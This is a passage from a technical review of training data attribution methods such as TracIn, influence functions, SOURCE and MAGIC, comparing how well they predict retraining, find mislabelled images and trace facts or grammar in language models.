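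Bae and colleagues compared the methods using scores from a single trained model and scores combined over ten models. The table gives their results for a three-layer network trained for 20 epochs on about 6,000 Fashion-MNIST images. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained ten networks on each, for a total of 1,000. TracIn and SOURCE each used six checkpoints per run.

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
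|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.03, so the gap between TracIn and influence functions is unlikely to be chance. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.24 when each method uses ten models. Averaging removes only errors that differ between runs, so TracIn's failure to improve suggests that its main error is shared across runs, as we would expect if the problem is the missing curvature.

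A more detailed record of the training path seems to matter less than how a method combines the effects along it. HYDRA uses the parameters from every training step but, like TracIn, ignores how later steps change the effects of earlier ones. It did no better than TracIn did with six checkpoints. SOURCE, which accounts for curvature, has more than twice TracIn's linear datamodeling score (LDS).

Retraining doesn't always give better scores. Bae and colleagues also trained 512 networks on random halves of the data and scored each example by comparing the networks trained on it with those that weren't. This method reached an LDS of only 0.11, probably because 512 runs are too few to separate the effects of thousands of examples.

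They repeated the LDS comparison on other tasks, with 100 subsets each time:

| Task | Model | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting concrete strength and Parkinson's symptoms | Three-layer networks | 10,000 per dataset |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 2,000 |
| Three text classification tasks | BERT | 500 per task |
| Language modelling on WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 500 |

SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used a single model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when each used ten. The methods usually ranked the same when a different fraction of the data was removed.

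SOURCE's advantage over influence functions may be partly due to the choice of damping. Bae and colleagues set the damping for influence functions to 0.00000001, to match TRAK, which uses none. SOURCE in effect has damping that depends on the length of training. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the earlier formula $1/(\bar\eta K)$ gives about 0.0018 after allowing for momentum, which is nearly 200,000 times larger. An influence function with this much damping would probably have come closer to SOURCE's results.

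The approximate inverse also makes predictions less accurate. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2025 that replacing EK-FAC's inverse with the more accurate one from ASTRA improved the predictions of both influence functions and SOURCE. This is compatible with the earlier finding that solver error accounts for little of the gap between influence functions and retraining, because that study measured differences in a network's outputs on its training set. Moving in a flat direction barely changes those outputs, but an error in that direction can still change the prediction for a new query.

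### Removing the top-ranked examples

The LDS evaluates a method's scores for the whole training set, but a developer may only want to know which examples a prediction depends on most. Bae and colleagues tested this on 100 correctly classified test examples. For each one, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the model and checked whether the prediction became wrong. They tried up to six removal sizes with three training runs each, so testing one method could take 1,800 runs.

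On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, a text classification task and a set of rotated digits, removing the examples chosen by SOURCE flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods. This was true on CIFAR-10 even though SOURCE didn't have the highest LDS there with ten models. So a method can be better at finding the most important examples without being better at ranking random subsets.

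### Stopping early and training in stages

TracIn does better than influence functions when training is short. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in Fashion-MNIST and the concrete dataset, then trained for only three epochs so that the networks wouldn't overfit. TracIn had a higher LDS than influence functions on both datasets, the reverse of the result after 20 epochs, but SOURCE still did best.

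The earlier comparison of weights explains why. Training hasn't settled in directions with curvature below $1/(\bar\eta K)$. For Fashion-MNIST, this threshold is about 0.0018 after the full 20 epochs but 0.036 in the short run, which also used a lower learning rate, so many more directions are still unsettled in the short run. The influence function's weight of $1/s$ is too large in those directions, and TracIn's equal weights are closer to correct.

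The corrupted labels could also have affected the ranking, since the longer runs used clean data. A test on linear and logistic regression gives clearer evidence about convergence. After three epochs, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, even though the loss was convex. Its advantage shrank as training continued, so incomplete convergence can cause errors in influence functions even without the complications of a deep network.

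The effect of removing data is even harder to predict when training has two stages. In one experiment, Bae and colleagues trained a network for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing data from the first set would affect queries from the second. In a similar experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. Each experiment used 2,000 retrained models to measure the LDS.

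Influence functions and TRAK can't represent two stages of training, so Bae and colleagues gave them the combined dataset. For SOURCE, they treated each stage as a segment and computed scores only for the first. SOURCE performed strongly in both experiments. Across the short and two-stage runs, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods, even when they used ten models.

### Predicting a single run

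The LDS in these experiments compares scores with outputs averaged over several random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom instead test whether MAGIC can predict one particular run. They remove a random subset of the training data and retrain with the same starting parameters and data order.

MAGIC was compared with existing methods, including TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC but not TracIn. For a ResNet-9 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each method predicted the losses on 50 test images after retraining without different 1% subsets of the training data. The average correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions and responses, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

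MAGIC's 0.96 and SOURCE's 0.46 measure different things. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error in predicting a run into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from randomness in training. Fixing the seed eliminates the error from randomness. Averaging over seeds also reduces it, but the method then has to predict an average over runs instead of the result of a single run.

Suppose the effect of removing a subset has two independent parts, one common to all seeds and one specific to the seed. If both parts vary equally between subsets, the average effect across seeds and the effect for a single seed have a correlation of only 0.71. A method that predicts one of them perfectly would therefore look mediocre when tested against the other.

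TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions are therefore at a disadvantage in the fixed-seed test. Ilyas and Engstrom describe earlier methods as predicting average behaviour. The figure of 0.25 shows that these methods are poor guides to what would have happened in a specific run, but it doesn't measure how well they predict average behaviour.

The tests also removed different amounts of data, half for SOURCE and 1% for MAGIC's figure, and a linear estimate is more accurate when less is removed. For classifiers, Bae and colleagues predicted the margin (how strongly the model favours the correct label) instead of the loss.

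### When an exact derivative stops working

Even an exact derivative can fail to predict the effect of removing data if training is too long or too sensitive. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models learning arithmetic, using the implementation in Bergson, an open-source attribution library (Quirke and colleagues, 2026). The models had 86 million or 152 million parameters and trained on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic. The queries were problems requiring an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

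The calculation overflowed on a full training run of 30,518 steps, and almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step backwards through training. At that rate, it grows by a factor of $10^{38}$, roughly the limit of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, in about 20,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, and with so few, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7. The limited scores are also no longer exact derivatives, so this test doesn't show how well an exact full-run derivative would have predicted retraining.

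MAGIC's predictions were much more accurate over short windows of training. For the 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues started from four different checkpoints and trained for 100 more steps on new data. They removed 1% of the new data at a time, repeated the window from the same checkpoint, and compared the changes in loss with MAGIC's predictions. They used 48 subsets and eight queries for each window. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the other, which began just as the model was starting to solve the held-out problems.

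In tests on the smaller model, accuracy fell quickly as the window got longer. Each block is a passage of 512 tokens.

| Length of window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 512 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 100 steps | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 steps | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 200 steps | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 steps | 256 | −0.08 |

The last three rows have the same batch size, so they are good evidence that longer windows are harder to predict. The effect of batch size is less clear, because the windows with the largest batches were also the shortest. MAGIC's ResNet-9 run took 600 steps and still gave a correlation of 0.96, so a few hundred steps is not a universal limit. However, Ilyas and Engstrom had adapted the training procedure for that run to make it smooth.

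Making training smooth can also stop a model from learning. One way to smooth training is to add a constant under the square root in Adam's update, which prevents parameters with tiny gradients from taking very large steps. This constant is separate from the damping in an influence function. In the short windows, a constant of 0.000001 gave an LDS of 0.96, while leaving it out gave non-finite scores. Lee and colleagues tried much larger constants to stabilise the full run, but the resulting models solved none of the 200 held-out problems.

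| Training procedure, 86-million-parameter model | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 189 of 200 |
| Limiting the size of each gradient | 193 of 200 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | 194 of 200 |
| Constant of 0.0001 or 0.01 in Adam's update | 0 of 200 |

Limiting the gradients or switching to Muon preserved the model's ability, and scores for a short window of training with Muon had an LDS of 0.84. But no tested setting both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

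### What carries over to another run

Scores that are accurate for one run may be of little use for another. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used the same blocks but different batch sizes, optimisers or constants in Adam's update. The rankings of the blocks were almost uncorrelated across these windows (−0.01 to 0.09) and across models trained with different seeds (0.00 to 0.08).

The fixed-seed and averaged tests should be kept apart because scores that are almost perfect for their own run may be poor estimates of the effect common to all runs. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05 because they share a small common effect, one run's scores have a correlation of only about 0.22 with that effect. Averaging the scores from 20 runs would raise this correlation to about 0.72. A developer who wants to predict what a new model would do therefore needs MAGIC scores from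 many runs.

Broader patterns were more stable. The four types of arithmetic data were worked examples, separate arithmetic facts, verbal explanations and code. Across runs, worked examples and arithmetic facts were overrepresented in the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removal by deleting one type at a time from a further stage of training. They did three runs for each type and three in which they deleted random blocks.

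| Data removed | Share of the most helpful 5%, relative to share of the data | Average problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 0 |
| Arithmetic facts | 2.14 | 126 |
| Code | 1.39 | 139 |
| Verbal explanations | 1.21 | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | | 148 |

The four types rank in the same order in both columns, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so deleting them may have prevented the model from learning either the arithmetic or the format.

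Adding up the scores wouldn't have predicted the collapse. Worked examples were also over-represented among the most harmful 5% of blocks, and their average score was close to zero. A group of examples can be essential even when the effects of small changes to its members mostly cancel, because removing the whole group takes the model far outside the range where a linear estimate works.

### Continuing from the finished model

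Another way to test a score is to see how an example affects further training of the finished model. Schioppa and colleagues did this in 2023 to investigate why influence functions predict retraining poorly. They question assumptions about convexity, the stability of the inverse Hessian, the training trajectory and parameter divergence.

The first two assumptions concern the loss surface and the inverse of its Hessian, so they mainly affect influence functions. The other two also affect TracIn. Its scores predict the effect of removing an example only if the rest of training would have followed nearly the same path without it. Both methods also assume that a linear approximation stays accurate as the parameters change.

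Schioppa and colleagues argue that divergence is the most serious limitation. Two runs that differ only in the weight of one example can move further apart, even when they share all random choices. In a direction with curvature −5, close to the lowest value they found in a ResNet, a learning rate of 0.01 increases the difference by 5% at each step, so it is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. In their experiments with BERT and ResNet models, influence functions lost predictive power as training continued.

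They therefore recommend using the scores for short interventions, which don't require forecasting a whole training run. In their experiments, a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples were enough to correct wrong predictions.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that, in path-based methods, the error from the attribution algorithm itself depends on the learning rate and the length of the trajectory. It finds a larger source of error in the training configuration, which it addresses with a version of the score for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. A score that assumes the wrong optimiser can therefore be inaccurate even over a short trajectory.

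Wei and colleagues ran a more extensive test of further training. They used small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a BERT model that classifies sentence sentiment. For each tabular dataset, they chose 100 training examples and continued training with each one left out in turn, using 100 random orders of the data. This took 10,000 training runs per dataset. For the image and text models, they chose 50 examples, which took 5,000 runs each.

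To leave out an example, they subtracted a small share of its loss at every step, a technique from Schioppa and colleagues. They then subtracted the average change across all the left-out examples from each result, which removed most of the effect of training for longer. They measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the predicted and measured effects, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional.

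Grad-Dot often started well and then became less accurate. Influence functions were steadier but never matched Grad-Dot's best results. The Gauss-Newton version of LiSSA was consistently more accurate than the version with the true Hessian. All the methods did much worse on the image and text models than on the tabular ones.

The number of further steps can explain why Grad-Dot predicts well at first and then gets worse. As with the unrolled derivative, all directions have nearly equal weight after a few steps, which is close to Grad-Dot's equal weighting, but after many steps the weights approach those of the influence function.

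The earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 shows the change. The query's gradient is (1, 1), the two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the learning rate is 0.1. Each cell gives the cosine similarity with the effects of further training, assuming the gradients and curvature stay constant.

| Further steps | Grad-Dot | Influence function, damping 0.01 | Influence function, damping matched to steps |
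|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the damping is $1/(rK)$ for $K$ steps at learning rate $r$, so it falls from 10 to 0.01 as $K$ grows. This damping keeps the influence function accurate at every run length, because it makes the function behave like Grad-Dot in short runs. Wei and colleagues also suggest using damping to move between the two methods. They used a damping of 0.01 for conjugate gradients and LiSSA because it matched further training better than 0.001, as we would expect if the runs were fairly short.

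The example doesn't explain why influence functions never did as well as Grad-Dot at its best. The curvature may have changed during further training. LiSSA also became less accurate on the larger models, which suggests that the approximate inverse was part of the problem.

Averaging over random orders improved the match for every method, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. This may explain why Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence functions held steady, while Schioppa and colleagues found that it declined. Schioppa and colleagues used deterministic runs, so their results didn't average out the differences specific to each run. The studies also used different models and amounts of further training, so averaging may not be the whole explanation.

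Grad-Dot can be inaccurate even when training is short. Lee and colleagues tested it on six of their short windows, using the same retrained subsets as for MAGIC. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model's four windows and was 0.21 and 0.13 on the larger model's two. MAGIC's LDS on the same six windows ranged from 0.57 to 0.99.

The results differ partly because Lee and colleagues predicted individual runs, whereas Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 runs. Grad-Dot uses only the starting checkpoint, so its ranking is the same whatever batch size or data order follows, but the measured rankings changed almost completely. The arithmetic models also trained with AdamW, whose updates don't follow the plain gradients that Grad-Dot compares.

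Both studies test TracIn only in its simplest form, Grad-Dot, which is TracInCP with one checkpoint. They show how well a single gradient product predicts further training, but they don't test whether adding more checkpoints would help. Bae and colleagues test TracIn as a sum over several checkpoints, both with the LDS and by removing the top-ranked examples.

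## Do the two methods pick out the same training examples?

Influence functions and gradient products often rank different training examples highest, even on the same network. Researchers seldom compare the two rankings directly, so it is hard to say how much they differ. They usually test each method on a task with known answers, such as finding mislabelled images or the documents from which a model learned a fact. TracIn has found more mislabelled images than influence functions, while the best results on language models' training text have mostly come from scores with a curvature correction.

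### How much the rankings overlap

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without certain kinds of sentences, then checked whether K-FAC, TrackStar and Grad-Cos scores could find those sentences in the training data. For each query, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the grammatical feature being tested. For one feature, a type of question, K-FAC's top ten contained 5.0 such sentences on average and Grad-Cos's contained 3.7, so the two lists differed by at least 1.3 sentences per query on average. For the other three features, the minimum difference is between 0.9 and 1.8 sentences. The real difference could be much larger, since two lists can each contain five relevant sentences without sharing any.

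A second experiment gives a stronger bound. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts. When only one document taught each fact, EK-FAC ranked that document first for 70% of queries, while Grad-Dot did so for fewer than 35%. The two methods therefore ranked different documents first for at least 35% of queries.

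Some disagreement comes from how researchers implement a method. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of computing K-FAC scores for the same model. Adding EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction barely changed the ranking, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. But when they replaced random projections of the gradients with a low-rank approximation of the query gradients, the correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.75, depending on the feature. They used only 16 queries per feature. Although the low-rank version ranked the training data quite differently, it found nearly as many relevant sentences, trailing the best version by at most 6 percentage points on the retrieval test.

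Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of fine-tuned models by Jaburi and colleagues, in which EK-FAC and scores without a curvature correction often match. The citation appears in a comparison of how well the methods perform, so it may mean that the scores were equally accurate, not that they chose the same examples.

Most comparisons also leave out the training path. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) report results for "TracIn" using only the final checkpoint, which reduces it to Grad-Dot. Sindlinger and colleagues also use only the final model. These studies can show the effect of adding a curvature correction but not of including earlier checkpoints.

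There are a few exceptions. Yu and colleagues use eight checkpoints. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses five for a text classification task, with scores averaged over 20 training runs, and six for a language model, with scores averaged over 10. For the language model, it computes TracIn and EK-FAC scores on the same runs and the same 48 layers, so the choice of runs or layers can't explain a difference between the two methods.

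### Finding mislabelled images

The best-known evidence for TracIn comes from a test with deliberately wrong labels. Garima and colleagues trained a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then relabelled 10% of the training images, each with the wrong class to which the network had given the highest probability. These errors are probably harder to find than random ones, because the new label is often plausible.

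They trained a 56-layer ResNet on the altered data and ranked the images by self-influence. A mislabelled image should rank high because training on it greatly lowers its own loss but does little to lower the loss on other images. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels with TracInCP, but fewer than 50% with influence functions or with representer points, a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. Checking the first 10,000 of the 50,000 training images would therefore find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors with TracInCP and fewer than 2,500 with either of the other methods.

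Correcting the errors found by TracInCP also improved the network's test accuracy more. The wrong labels had lowered it from 93.4% to 87.0%.

The checkpoints may explain much of this advantage. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the altered training set, so it misclassified only about 200 images and must have learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels. Most mislabelled images would therefore have had small gradients by the end of training. TracInCP used checkpoints from every 30 epochs, including early ones when the network was still learning those labels. But the methods also differ in whether they use curvature, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

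Garima and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST using all of a network's parameters, and TracIn again found more of the errors than influence functions did. Using every training step instead of selected checkpoints helped TracIn only slightly. However, to compute the influence functions, they had to estimate the inverse Hessian with a randomised method that sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores, so influence functions might have done better with a more accurate inverse.

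Influence functions did well on an easier version of this task, the small MNIST experiment with random labels by Bae, Ng and colleagues. The experiment didn't include TracIn, but its result suggests that influence functions aren't inherently bad at finding label errors.

Self-influence is also a limited test of attribution because it doesn't measure how one example affects another. For TracInCP, it measures only the lengths of an example's own gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) found that gradient attribution was no better than gradient length or the similarity of internal representations at detecting mislabelled examples or planted backdoors, which are training examples that teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. A method can therefore find label errors without being able to explain a prediction on a new image.

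### Which layers the scores include

Both methods used only the last layer in the CIFAR-10 test. *Datamodels* (2022) did the same for the influence functions it used as a baseline. This shortcut can change the ranking. Grad-Dot for a whole network is the sum of the gradient products for its layers. Suppose two training images have these products with a query:

| Training image | Last layer | Earlier layers | Whole network |
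|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last layer alone puts the first image ahead, while the whole network puts the second ahead.

Studies of language models score different parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the output layer and the word embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and score the layers between them. Yu and colleagues score only the roughly 130 million parameters that LoRA adds to the model. The CIFAR-10 result in TracIn's favour comes from the output layer, which Sindlinger and colleagues exclude, so the two studies don't contradict each other even though they favour different methods.

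### Grammar in language models

Before testing any attribution scores, Sindlinger and colleagues tried to identify the data a model had learned from. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical feature, they trained a second model without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably taught the first model those answers.

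Each query was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked 5 million training sentences by their score on the grammatical sentence minus their score on the ungrammatical one. Subtracting removes much of the influence of what the two sentences share, such as the words "boy" and "hurt".

The table shows what percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the feature, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally appear only with a negative or in a question.

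| Feature | Queries | Grad-Cos | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" with a quantifier such as "few" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four features. All three methods scale the gradients to length 1, so Grad-Cos's lower scores can't be due to outliers with long gradients. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a curvature correction helps with this task.

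The type of correction matters, though. Sindlinger and colleagues describe Grad-Cos as consistently the weakest method, but on the "Which girls ran?" questions it found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar, possibly because TrackStar reduces the weight of gradient directions that are especially strong in the queries. If all the queries use the same construction, this could remove part of the signal the method is supposed to find.

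The labels for these questions were also imperfect, so some retrieved sentences were probably counted wrongly. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter caught had the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. The result for negative polarity items comes from only 33 queries, and each model was trained with a single random seed, so the smaller differences in the table may not hold up in another run.

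Sindlinger and colleagues also tested BM25, a search method that scores a text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found reflexive pronouns perfectly, which isn't surprising because the researchers had identified them by searching for the same words. It matched the best attribution method on the "Which girls ran?" questions and did worse on the other two features.

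Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn to match a pronoun to its subject. For reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, finding the feature required subtracting the score on the ungrammatical sentence. Without this subtraction, the rankings mostly reflected other similarities. This is a practical problem for attribution because a developer explaining an ordinary prediction may have no such sentence for comparison.

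### Facts are harder to isolate

The same study tested facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one. On facts with enough support in the training data, accuracy fell surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts in the first corpus and 261 in the second met the requirement that the full model could recall them and the filtered model couldn't.

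The top-scoring sentences were relevant less often than for most of the grammatical features. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the first corpus and 26% in the second. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. LESS uses a similar scaling to avoid favouring short responses, so the scaling can introduce one text-length bias while correcting another.

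These fragments may be correct results. A model can answer "Buenos Aires" partly because the name was common in its training data, and a fragment that repeats the name could make that answer more likely without stating any fact. A test that counts only sentences with both names would still score such a fragment as a miss.

### Word search against attribution

Fact tracing means finding the training documents that support a fact. In early tests, simple word search did better than attribution. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on facts it hadn't known and found that BM25, a word-search method, located the supporting examples better than TracIn, an attribution method. They also cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, in which TrackStar, another attribution method, found fewer passages that stated the relevant fact than BM25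 did.

BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking whether or not the model had learned the fact. Its success shows that the questions and the supporting documents shared distinctive words. An attribution method that misses these documents may still have found text that affected the model in other ways.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison fairer by paraphrasing the text to reduce shared wording. Their benchmark also covers choosing training data and filtering out toxic examples, and it includes Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, LESS, EK-FAC and another approximation to influence functions. No method was best across all tasks, and methods that don't use attribution sometimes did just as well. Yu and colleagues cite DATE-LM as a benchmark where BM25 did worse than the gradient methods, the opposite of the earlier results.

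In the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. When they added examples of safe responses to toxic requests, the attribution methods did substantially worse, which suggests that the methods had been selecting examples partly by topic or style rather than by whether they taught the model to behave badly.

### A benchmark with invented facts

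Yu and colleagues built a benchmark in which they could change one property of the data at a time. They invented functions that each return a fixed value and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on documents describing them. Because the functions were invented, the model couldn't have learned about them during pretraining. The test questions about each function used wording that didn't appear in its documents.

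The experiment used 50 facts, each taught to the model with 1 to 50 documents, and measured recall. For a fact with 50 documents, for example, recall was the share of those documents ranked in the top 50.

| Method | One document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| TracIn with eight checkpoints | Below 0.35 | Below 0.35 |
| Grad-Dot | Below 0.35 | Below 0.35 |

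EK-FAC did much better than both path-based TracIn and Grad-Dot here, so using more checkpoints didn't make up for the missing curvature correction. TracIn's results may have been worse because it used the formula for SGD, although the model was trained with AdamW.

The researchers then added distractors, short lines worded exactly like the questions but about different functions. TRAK's recall fell to zero and EK-FAC's also fell. In a second task, the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending stalled vehicles to one of them. No gradient method achieved recall above 0.32, so EK-FAC's advantage didn't extend to every kind of fact. BM25 did well throughout because the documents and questions shared distinctive names and properties.

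### Changing the loss can matter more than curvature

Yu and colleagues traced much of the poor recall to how scores combine a document's tokens. Only a few tokens in each document stated the answer, and the model often predicted them confidently after training. Under cross-entropy, confident predictions have small gradients, so other tokens dominated the document's score.

To counteract this, they replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the two losses are

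$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p,\qquad L_{\mathrm{NLO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and their gradients differ only in length:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{NLO}}$$

Suppose a document contains an answer token with a probability of 0.99 and an irrelevant token with a probability of 0.2. Cross-entropy multiplies their log-odds gradients by 0.01 and 0.8, so the irrelevant token gets 80 times the answer token's weight. The log-odds loss weights them equally. The researchers also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document, so that a few important words could still raise the score of a long, mostly irrelevant document.

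They tested both changes on Grad-Dot, using the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

With both changes, Grad-Dot, EK-FAC and a compressed version of TracIn all had nearly perfect recall on the function task, so their different treatments of curvature and the training path hardly mattered. The sorting rules remained harder, although the same changes helped several methods there too.

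Yu and colleagues also tested their changes on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts, by retraining the model without the documents each method ranked highest. The table shows how far factual accuracy fell when the most documents were removed, averaged over eight seeds. A larger fall means the method found documents that mattered more.

| Method | Original score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 7% | 23% |
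| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

The changed scores use the log-odds loss and, except for TRAK, only the top ten tokens. Most of the gain came from changing the loss. EK-FAC was still twice as effective as Grad-Dot, even though the two had been nearly equal at finding the documents about invented functions. This suggests that a curvature correction can help predict the effects of removal even when it isn't needed for retrieval, though the benchmarks use different data, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

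The improvement is surprising because the model was trained with cross-entropy, and the influence function derived for that loss uses cross-entropy gradients. But that derivation covers a small change in the weight of one document, while this test removed many documents at once. The log-odds loss probably helps because it stops the score from discounting documents the model has already learned, which is the problem Hammoudeh and Lowd found with the handwritten zeros.

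### Why finding and forecasting can disagree

A score can accurately predict the effect of removing any one document and still fail a retrieval test. Suppose a training set has two documents that state a fact, one that teaches the format of the answer, and one that is unrelated. The second column below shows how much the query's loss rises when each document alone is left out of training.

| Document | Effect of removal | Score X | Score Y |
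|---|---|---|---|
| First statement of the fact | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Second statement of the fact | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Example of the answer format | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Score X exactly predicts the effect of removing each document on its own, but its top two documents include only one statement of the fact, so its precision is 50%. Score Y ranks both statements in its top two, so its precision is 100%, but its rank correlation with those effects is zero. If we removed both statements together, the loss might rise far more than the 0.04 that Score X predicts, and Score Y would then be the better guide.

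This also offers another explanation for EK-FAC's falling recall in the benchmark with invented functions. With 50 documents for each fact, removing any one of them would probably change very little. A score that correctly predicted this would not necessarily rank all 50 highly, but the benchmark would count each one it ranked too low as a failure.

Retrieval tests and the LDS also depend on different parts of the ranking. Suppose a training set has 10,000 documents. Ten of them each change the query's loss by 1, and the other 9,990 have effects with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If the effects are additive, each document contributes to the variance between random subsets in proportion to the square of its effect. The ten important documents together contribute 10 units, and the rest contribute about 100.

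A score that is exactly correct for the ten important documents and zero for all the others would give perfect results on a retrieval test, but its correlation with the results of retraining on random subsets would be about $\sqrt{10/110}$, or 0.30. A score that is correct for the other 9,990 documents and zero for the important ten would have a correlation of about 0.95 but would find none of the ten.

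SOURCE's results also differed between tests. It usually had the highest LDS in the tests by Bae and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues found that its recall on the invented functions was below 0.35. They used a simplified version that left out the step that carries an example's effect from one segment of training to the next, so the full method might have done better.
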